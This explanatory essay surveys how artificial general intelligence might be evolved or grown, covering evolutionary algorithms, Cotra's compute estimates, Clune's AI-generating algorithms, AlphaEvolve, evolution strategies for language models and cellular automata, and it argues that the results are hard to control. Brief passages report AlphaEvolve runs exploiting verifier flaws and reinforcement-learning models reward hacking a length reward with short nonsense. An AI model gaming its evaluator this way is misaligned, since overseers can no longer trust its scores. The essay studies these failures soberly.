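# Evolving and Growing Artificial General Intelligence, and Why the Results Are Hard to Control

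## What does it mean to evolve or grow an artificial intelligence?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that finds designs and programs through variation and selection, the two processes Darwin used to explain how living things adapt to their surroundings. The engineer writes a procedure to find a solution instead of designing it herself. The procedure generates candidate solutions, scores them, and copies the better ones with random changes, repeating until one does well enough. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes this as a change in the role of evolution, from a theory that explained the past to a tool for making new things, from satellite booms to robot controllers.

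Some researchers want to use this approach to create artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is at least as smart as humans. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argued for "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for the architectures, learning rules and training environments that general intelligence needs. Others would grow an intelligence from simple local rules, such as those of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update based on their neighbours' states. Critics and some proponents expect the results to be hard to predict, understand or control. Much of that dispute depends on what the designer of such a process specifies and what she leaves to the search.

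### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm works on a collection of candidate solutions, called a population. The first population is usually random, and its solutions are usually poor. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The program tests every candidate and gives it a number, its fitness. The rule that produces the number is the fitness function.
2. It selects parents, with a preference for high scores.
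3. It may recombine them, which means that it builds an offspring from pieces of two parents. (Nothing limits a programmer to two, and Eiben and colleagues mention crossover schemes with more.)
4. It mutates the offspring: a procedure called the mutation operator makes small random changes.
5. The offspring take the places of weaker candidates, and the next round begins.

With a population of 100, for example, the program might keep the 20 best and fill the other 80 places with their altered descendants.

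This can count as evolution in the literal sense because Darwin's argument rests on three conditions, which Lewontin (1970) set out in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in these rates. While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs. His examples also include molecules. In test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, an enzyme copied strands of RNA, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. When a substance that inhibits copying was present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes.

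Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers new formulations. The summary is general enough to apply to computing. A file meets all three conditions if a program copies it with errors and the file's contents affect how often it is copied.

### Ten bits

A toy problem shows how such a search behaves. Each candidate is a string of ten bits, and its fitness is the number of ones, so the best string is ten ones. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) studies the simplest algorithm for this problem, which has one parent and one offspring. The parent starts as a random string. In each trial, the algorithm copies the parent and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/10, independently of the others. The copy replaces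 the parent if it scores at least as well.

Suppose that one zero remains. The copy improves on its parent only if that zero flips, which has probability 0.1, and all nine ones stay the same, which has probability 0.9^9, or about 0.387. The probability of both is about 0.0387, so the last step takes about 26 trials on average (1/0.0387). About 57% of trials produce a worse string, which the algorithm throws away. Another 35% produce an exact copy, and about 4% flip the zero but also flip one of the ones, which leaves the score unchanged.

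Earlier steps are easier. The recurrence that Hwang and colleagues give for this algorithm yields these values for ten bits:

| Zeros left | Chance that one trial improves the score | Average number of trials still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 49 |
| 4 | 20.2% | 46 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 42 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 36 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 26 |

More than half of the work goes into the last part. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) compares this slowdown to collecting coloured coupons at random. On average, a collector with half of the colours finds a new one in every two draws, and a collector with 90% of them finds a new one in every ten.

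So blind variation is wasteful, because the mutation operator has no information about which bit is wrong. A person who could see the string would fix it in one move. But blind variation with selection needs far fewer trials than random guessing, because selection keeps each improvement and the correct bits don't all have to appear at once. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so random guessing would take 1,024 draws on average to hit the right one. The algorithm needs about 48 trials from a random start. The gap widens quickly as the string gets longer. For a thousand bits, the formula of Hwang and colleagues gives about 17,000 trials, while the number of possible strings has 302 digits.

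The flip rate also illustrates Lewontin's conditions. At a rate of zero there is no variation, so nothing can evolve. At a rate of one half the offspring is a new random string that inherits nothing from its parent, and the chance of success falls back to 1 in 1,024 per trial. The best rate for the last step is between these, at exactly 1/10. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) establishes that, in general, this algorithm does best on this problem with a rate of 1/n for a string of n bits.

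This speed depends on a fitness function that rewards partial success. If the score were 1 for ten ones and 0 for everything else, the algorithm would have nothing to guide it. Hwang and colleagues cite problems that other researchers constructed on which the algorithm takes on the order of n^n steps, far more than the 2^n needed to try every string. They also cite a problem that takes exponential time with mutation alone but polynomial time with recombination, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a power of the problem's size. The power of evolution therefore varies with the score and the operators, both of which a person chooses.

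### Genotype, phenotype and growth

In the ten-bit problem, the algorithm copies and scores the same object, but evolutionary algorithms usually copy a description and score what is built from it. Biologists call the inherited description the genotype and the organism that develops from it the phenotype, and computer scientists use the same terms. For a neural network that steers a robot, the genotype may be a list of numbers in a file, and the phenotype is the network running in the robot. Mutation changes the genotype, but the fitness function measures only what the phenotype does.

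The simplest way to get from genotype to phenotype is a direct encoding, in which each part of the phenotype has its own entry in the genotype. Tarapore and Mouret (2014), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, call it the most widely used scheme in the field and easy to implement. But each added entry multiplies the number of possible genotypes, so the search space grows exponentially with the length of the genotype. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and Tarapore and Mouret consider it almost surely impossible to evolve anything like it with a direct encoding.

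The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly one for every 33,000 connections. Some of the brain's structure comes from learning, and much of the rest comes from growth. A single cell divides, the daughter cells respond to their neighbours, and the same genes act repeatedly in different places. A developmental encoding imitates this process. The genotype holds rules for growing a system, and a program must carry out the growth before the system can be scored.

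The chapter *Indirect encodings* in *Neuroevolution*, a textbook by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), explains the advantage of indirect encoding with a four-legged robot. Under a direct encoding, the movement of each leg has to evolve separately. If the genotype can hold one rule for "leg" and apply it four times, the movement has to evolve only once, and a later improvement reaches all four legs together. The chapter also describes a 2001 experiment in which Gregory Hornby and Jordan Pollack evolved table designs. Growth rules produced better tables than a direct encoding did, and produced them sooner. These tables had repeated and symmetrical parts, as furniture usually does, while the directly encoded ones looked pieced together.

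Frédéric Gruau's "cellular encoding", developed in the 1990s, uses a few rules to grow neural networks of different sizes. Growth starts from one cell that connects the network's input to its output. Instructions in the genotype make the cell divide in sequence or in parallel, or change a connection. Eight steps produce a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With one more instruction, "start again from the top", and a counter, the same genotype grows networks that compute whether the number of active inputs is odd, for as many inputs as the counter allows.

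A genotype can also be compact without growth. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023) treats developmental encodings as one family of indirect encodings, alongside methods such as HyperNEAT, which skips growth and describes a network's connections with a function of the network's geometry. All indirect encodings make the genotype harder to read than a direct encoding, which shows the network's wiring before it runs. With a developmental encoding, one generally has to grow the system to find out what it is, and changing a single rule may affect it in many places.

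### How evolution differs from gradient training

Engineers make today's leading AI systems mainly by another method, gradient training. The designer fixes the architecture of a neural network, which contains a very large number of adjustable weights, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The computer runs the network on some examples, then works backwards through it, using calculus to find how steeply a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times.

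Gradient descent needs a full description of how the output depends on each weight, and that dependence must be smooth enough to have a slope. Evolution needs only a way to copy the system with changes and a score at the end. It can therefore alter things that have no slope, such as the number of neurons, the text of a program or the shape of a robot's body, and it can work on a system whose internal workings nobody has described.

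An evolutionary algorithm gets less information from each test than a method that uses slopes. A fitness test gives one number, while a backward pass through a network with a million weights gives a million slopes. In the ten-bit problem, if each bit can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope of the score is plus one for every bit. A method that can use the slopes raises all ten at once and finishes in a single large step. The evolutionary algorithm uses only the total score and takes about 48 trials.

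The designer also specifies different things in each method. In gradient training, she chooses the architecture, loss function, data and weight-update rule, and the computer finds the weights. An evolutionary search requires her to choose an encoding, operators, a fitness function and a selection rule. The computer then searches among the designs the encoding can express, which may include different architectures. The methods can be combined, with evolution choosing the structure of a network and gradient training setting its weights. Nobody writes down the behaviour of the finished system in either method. The worry that nobody designed the insides of an evolved AI therefore applies to trained networks too, and a case against evolution in particular needs further reasons.

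### From Turing's child machine to genetic programming

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate could write the whole program in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. He wanted a faster method.

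Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody could expect to make a good child machine on the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will fix it, and so needs fewer trials.

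Turing also noticed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments. He concluded that the machine would need other channels, such as a language in which to receive orders. He accepted that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

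Tarapore and Mouret trace the evolution of programs back to Richard Friedberg's work in 1959. In Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, at first to improve the shapes of objects in a flow of air or water. Their early versions had one parent and one offspring, like the ten-bit algorithm, but worked on measurements instead of bits. During the same years, John Holland at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms, which used populations of strings and relied mainly on recombination. He published his book on them in 1975. John Koza's genetic programming, which became widely known around 1990, evolves programs as trees and recombines them by exchanging branches. These methods mostly replaced the experimenter's insight into what to change, which Turing had counted on, with random variation and a great deal of computing.

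### Breeding and open-ended evolution

All of these methods resemble breeding cattle for milk. Eiben and colleagues describe livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction, which people have practiced for thousands of years. The breeder decides what counts as better and which animals mate. In a standard evolutionary algorithm, the programmer does the same through the fitness function and a central loop that carries out every selection and copy. Such a search has a natural end, because no mutation can improve the string once it consists of ten ones.

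Evolution on Earth has had no such end point. Nobody set a score, and an organism's fitness depends on surroundings that include other evolving organisms. Researchers call an artificial system open-ended if it keeps producing novel results without a fixed final goal. Clune describes algorithms of this kind as ones that "endlessly innovate". Open-ended systems appeal to people who want general intelligence because nobody has to define it first in a fitness function, but this also leaves unspecified what the system will become good at.

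Who controls the copying is a separate question from whether the evolution is open-ended. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An open-ended simulation on a laboratory's computer can run for years without a goal while the researchers can still stop it. A program that spreads from machine to machine may copy itself outside all human control, yet adapt only to the next machine's defences.

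## Could artificial evolution reach general intelligence, and what would it cost?

Evolution has already produced general intelligence once, which is the main reason to think artificial evolution could do it too. Clune calls Darwinian evolution the first algorithm to generate general intelligence and argues that this makes it the only approach "that we are certain can work". Variation and selection turned simple replicators into creatures with human minds, without guidance from anyone who understood minds. Computers can also carry out variation and selection, so they might get the same result on a large enough scale.

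Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two conclusions that people draw from the evolution of intelligence. The first is that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, the design can't be extremely hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search using evolutionary algorithms. Both conclusions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution to produce. The second also depends on an estimate of the computing power needed, which makes it much weaker.

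### Did evolution get lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show how hard it was to evolve, because people would observe this however hard it was. Suppose human-level intelligence appears on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on a planet where it appeared.

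Philosophers disagree about how much someone can infer from her own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading answers with an example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A person who knows all this finds that her room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone God created. A room number from one to ten was certain on heads but had only a 1% chance on tails, so she should assign heads a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before she saw her room number, tails was a hundred times as likely as heads, because it puts a hundred times as many people in her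 position. The room number favors heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

The Self-Indication Assumption very strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily. If easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely beforehand, the assumption makes easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce about that many times as many observers. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh such a factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little observation. They also point out that the same assumption makes a person certain that infinitely many observers like her exist, as long as she initially gave the idea any positive probability.

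Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Convergent evolution is evidence, because observers are guaranteed to find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry but not that anything like it evolved a second time. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants are another case. The step from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain therefore did not depend on a fluke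 that happened only to our ancestors.

This reply is only partial, as Shulman and Bostrom say themselves. The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. All of these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been the improbable part. Nor does convergence cover the last stretch, because no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. (Humans may have prevented that themselves, by occupying the niche and driving their closest relatives to extinction.)

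The timing of evolution on Earth suggests that intelligence required only a few hard steps, meaning steps that would each take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On planets where all n hard steps happen to be completed within that period, the chance that they were finished by time t is proportional to t^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 22%, which agrees with the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about three in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step fell within the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. However, the calculation limits only the number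 of hard steps, not how improbable each one was, and a single step could be improbable enough to make intelligence very rare.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not defeat it. That seems right for the evolution of clever animals from early nervous systems. This stage also matters most to an engineer, who already has the equivalent of cells and metabolism.

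### The price of repeating the search

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution used. She did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), to help estimate how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy. She compared the task with several biological quantities. One of these, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

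1. About 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment. This is roughly the number of nematodes, a group of tiny worms, alive today.
2. Each had a nervous system that performed about 10^4 operations per second. (One well-studied nematode has around 7,500 synapses.)
3. All nervous systems together therefore performed about 10^25 operations per second.
4. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.
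5. The product is 10^41 operations.

By Cotra's figures, the seven billion humans of 2020, at 10^15 operations per second each, add up to 7 × 10^24 operations per second, slightly less than the worms on which the estimate is based. For most of the past there were no humans, and later there were very few.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They wrote that simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The low end looks like a slip, because their simplest model needs about one operation per second for each neuron, so running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life would take 10^34.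 Over the year, that comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's figure. The most detailed models bring the total to about 3 × 10^51.

In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the computation used to train AI systems, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The evolution anchor, 10^41 operations, is 200 trillion times larger. At 10^25 operations per second, Grok 4's training corresponds to 50 seconds of evolution. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so that site would still need nearly two trillion years to reach 10^41.

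Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years. But part of the growth comes from companies spending more on each run, and no company can multiply its budget every year for two decades.

Engineers would not have to repeat evolution exactly, though, and both sources list ways to be more efficient. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. And a clever animal could still starve or be eaten, which made fitness a noisy measure of intelligence. An engineer can score intelligence directly, arrange the tests from easy to hard, and use much smaller populations. She can also replace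 the physical world with something that takes less computation to simulate, such as a game or a set of mathematical problems. Shulman and Bostrom say that for all anyone knows, these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table applies these savings to Cotra's estimate.

| Savings | Operations left | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 200 trillion times more |
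| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 2 billion times more |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 20,000 times more |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 50 billion times less |

The last row is not credible for this baseline, because one human brain performs about 10^16 operations in ten seconds by Cotra's figures. Savings that large are plausible only if the baseline is at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range. The table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the savings, which nobody has measured.

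Other considerations increase the computation required. The estimate covers only brains, so simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings would take more, and a simulation accurate down to the molecules would be infeasible. Cotra notes that for creatures with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. If intelligence took extraordinary luck to evolve, one planet's worth of computation wouldn't be enough.

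Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and treated it as close to an upper limit. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would suffice with 2020 methods. Her best argument is that gradient training is already far more efficient than evolution. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took less computation than all animal brains performed in one second. If gradient training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

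Her overall forecast, which put such AI in the 2050s, now looks too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to algorithms, whose efficiency improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected about 30%. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own text has 10^41.) He also finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast barely changes without them. The faster progress doesn't carry over to the evolution anchor, because it came in systems that people designed and trained with gradients. It reduced the compute needed to build AI that way, but left the compute needed to evolve a mind from scratch about the same.

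### Clune's three pillars

Clune accepts that natural evolution required "unfathomable amounts of computation", but he proposes to keep only what made it succeed. He contrasts this with the "manual path", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then fit them together. His partial list of these blocks has nearly sixty entries, from convolution to theory of mind, and he doubts that anyone could debug a machine made from dozens of interacting parts that are each hard to understand. He expects learning to replace hand design in learning systems, as it did in computer vision. Researchers there first wrote the whole system by hand, then wrote the features by hand and let the computer learn how to use them, and after 2012 let it learn everything.

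An AI-generating algorithm would rest on three pillars. The first is a search for architectures, the layouts of neural networks. When Clune wrote, an architecture found by automatic search held the record on ImageNet, a heavily studied image-recognition test. The second is a search for the learning algorithm, so that the system discovers how to learn instead of using a rule that a person wrote. The third is the automatic creation of environments to learn in, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied of the three.

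Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) explain in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* why the environments matter. An agent learns nothing more from a challenge it has already mastered, and very little from one far beyond its abilities, so it will eventually stop learning from any fixed simulator or dataset. Jiang and colleagues want a system that keeps generating new tasks at the edge of what the agent can do.

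Clune had already tried this on a small scale with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in the *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (POET, 2019). POET evolves obstacle courses together with the controllers of simulated two-legged walkers that cross them. A run starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and then repeats three operations. It mutates old courses to make new ones, with wider gaps, higher stumps, taller steps or rougher ground, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains each walker on its own course. It also regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

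The transfers were important. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a gait that dragged one knee. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up to get over them. The copy then moved back to the flat course and did better than the original ever had. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on the hardest courses POET had produced, the walkers failed. They also failed with a curriculum that led straight from flat ground to the target course. The courses that helped walkers progress were often ones that nobody would have chosen as preparation.

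POET supports the claim that agents can learn things in generated environments that they don't learn through direct training, but it is weak evidence about general intelligence. People chose the walker's body, the kinds of obstacle and the training method, and a process that varies features such as the height of stumps can't generate arithmetic problems. To go further, a system needs a way to describe a much wider range of environments and a way to tell which are worth learning from.

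Clune thinks AI-generating algorithms are more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but that they would probably produce a complex machine whose inner workings nobody understands. He expects different runs to produce very different, even alien, kinds of intelligence, and he wants researchers to study them afterwards much as neuroscientists study animals. He says general AI would bring unpredictable advances, including further advances in AI, and that his approach raises its own safety and ethical questions. Studying a mind after it exists puts researchers in a much weaker position than designing it would, and is safe only if the mind can do no harm in the meantime.

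### Will anyone evolve the learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the comparison with evolution misleads people about how general AI will arrive. Evolution shapes an animal's genome, which includes the rules by which the brain learns, and the brain then learns during the animal's life. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a machine-learning project, which he expects people to write, and the animal's lifetime to a training run.

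Byrnes thinks an automatic search that starts from very little is unlikely to do most of the design work, and his case is partly historical. People invented backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, and the main methods of reinforcement learning. Automatic search has mostly chosen settings within designs that people had already made, and Byrnes doesn't object to searches of that kind.

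The rest of the case is about how much computation the search would take. To score one candidate learning algorithm, the search has to run it long enough to learn general intelligence. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over 32 years. If each candidate needed that much computation before it could be scored, testing a million of them would take 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. The same computation could train a single hand-written algorithm on a vastly larger scale.

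Clune's side could reply that a search can test its candidates on small problems and use only the winners at full size. This works when success on the small problem predicts success on the large one, as it often has for architectures. There is less reason to expect this for a learning algorithm whose value lies in what it does with years of experience. Developments since 2019 mostly favour Byrnes so far. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers have converged on a few unified architectures, such as the transformer, which people designed, and that the bottleneck has moved to the data. The shift to data fits Clune's third pillar better than the other two.

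The disagreement also matters for control. People who write a learning algorithm can read it and decide what it rewards, even if they can't read what it learns. If the algorithm evolved instead, they would need to investigate both the algorithm and what it learns.

### Mutations that a language model proposes

Both estimates of what evolution would require assume blind mutation, which needs about 26 trials on average for the last step of the ten-bit problem. An operator that picked the right bit half the time, and left the others alone, would need two. Turing hoped that an experimenter who could trace a fault to its cause would provide this advantage. A language model trained on human text and code can now do part of that job.

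Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this with FunSearch, which they described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. FunSearch keeps a database of working programs. In each round it picks a few good ones, puts them into a prompt in order of score, and asks a language model to write a better version. The evaluator tests the new program, and FunSearch adds it to the database if it runs correctly. Separate groups of programs evolve side by side so that the whole search doesn't settle on one idea, and the system occasionally replaces the weakest groups with copies of programs from the stronger ones.

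FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Because FunSearch evolves the program and not the list of points, mathematicians could read the program to see how the construction works. The language model was weak by later standards, and the search took on the order of a million samples.

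Alexander Novikov and colleagues at the same company introduced AlphaEvolve in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (2025). It uses stronger models than FunSearch and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It can also propose edits throughout a large program, where FunSearch evolved a single short function, and can optimise several scores at once. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google also reported that one evolved scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres, and that faster code shortened the training of Gemini, its own language model, by 1%.

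Terence Tao, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Adam Zsolt Wagner later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, reporting the results in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several, although some runs exploited flaws in the verifier instead of solving the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses a similar loop to rewrite the code of the agent that proposes the changes.

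These results make evolutionary search need far less computation, but they don't show that evolution can produce intelligence from simple beginnings. The language model makes good mutations because it has already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge through expensive gradient training. The loop also depends on an evaluator that can score every candidate automatically, which is often possible in mathematics and programming. No comparable evaluator exists for general intelligence, and a poor substitute would steer the search towards whatever it happened to reward. The loop can improve parts of a system that people have built and trained with gradients, as it did with Gemini's training code. If such gains accumulate, evolution could contribute to general AI without repeating the evolutionary history whose computation Cotra estimated.

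### Evolving the weights of a language model

Evolution can also replace the gradient calculation in training. An evolution strategy of the modern kind starts from one set of weights and makes many copies, each with a little random noise added to every weight. It scores the copies and moves the original towards the noise that scored well. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the update, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in this form:

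estimated slope = (1 / nσ) × the sum, over n copies, of (score of the copy × its noise)

Here σ is the size of the noise. A case with one weight shows why the formula works. Suppose the score is minus the square of the weight, the weight is 2, and σ is 0.1. One copy gets noise of +1, so its weight becomes 2.1 and its score is −4.41. The other gets noise of −1, so its weight becomes 1.9 and its score is −3.61. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −4.41 + 3.61 = −0.8. Dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives −4, which is exactly the slope that calculus gives, without differentiating the score. The method is also easy to run on many computers at once. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct all the noise, so the machines need to exchange only the scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten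 minutes.

In a network with a billion weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest improvement, so testing a few dozen randomly changed copies should give an estimate of that direction that is nearly all noise. Most researchers therefore assumed that evolution strategies were useless for large language models.

Xin Qiu and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). They fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to several billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Across the models they tried, the evolution strategy outperformed two standard reinforcement learning methods. A plausible explanation is that pretraining leaves many directions in which a small change improves the model on a given task, so even a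 crude estimate finds some of them.

Qiu and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. They trained models to give concise answers using a reward that depended only on length. Under reinforcement learning, some models learned to produce short nonsense unless the researchers added a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy kept giving sensible answers without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the method rewards a range of similar models, so a trick that works for only one exact setting of the weights fails when noise is added. The result is narrow, because nonsense that stayed short under small changes to the weights would still score well, and the evolution strategy has no more information about the purpose of the reward than the other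 methods do.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, replaces the full table of noise for each layer with the product of two thin tables. With large populations, this makes training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random weights using only whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary gradient training handles badly. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies nearly match reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning for a similar amount of computation, but that models lose much more of their earlier abilities than they do with reinforcement learning.

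Companies have started to build on these methods. Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo in 2023, describes its approach as inspired by nature. Its researchers have used evolution to find ways of merging existing language models into new ones. In 2025 they released ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after only 150 samples. Here too, evolution starts from models that others had already trained with gradients.

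## How could intelligence be grown from cellular automata or a developmental program?

Merging language models and adding noise to their weights both start from a large trained system. An older proposal starts from a small set of local rules that build the system as they run, which is roughly how animals grow their brains. People can write the rules or evolve them. Cellular automata are the simplest systems for studying this idea because their rules are short enough to print and researchers can watch every cell.

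### One update by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update together in discrete time steps. The same rule table determines every cell's new state, based only on its present state and those of its neighbours. *Evolving Uniform and Non-uniform Cellular Automata Networks* (Sipper, 1997) traces the idea to Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in the 1940s.

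In the smallest interesting version, the cells form a row, each is 0 or 1, and each responds to itself and the cell on either side. Three cells can take eight patterns, so the table has eight entries and there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. This is Rule 110:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
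|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In words, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell on its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both neighbours are 1. Here are two updates on a ring of eight cells, where the last cell is the left neighbour of the first:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

In the first update, the first cell turns to 1 because the cell on its right is 1. The second cell stays at 1 because its left neighbour is 0. In the second update, that same cell has a 1 on both sides, so it turns to 0. A child could continue this by hand. Yet when Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das ran Rule 110 on 149 cells in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, small structures that are not described in the rule table formed, travelled along the row and collided.

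### Evolving a rule that counts a vote

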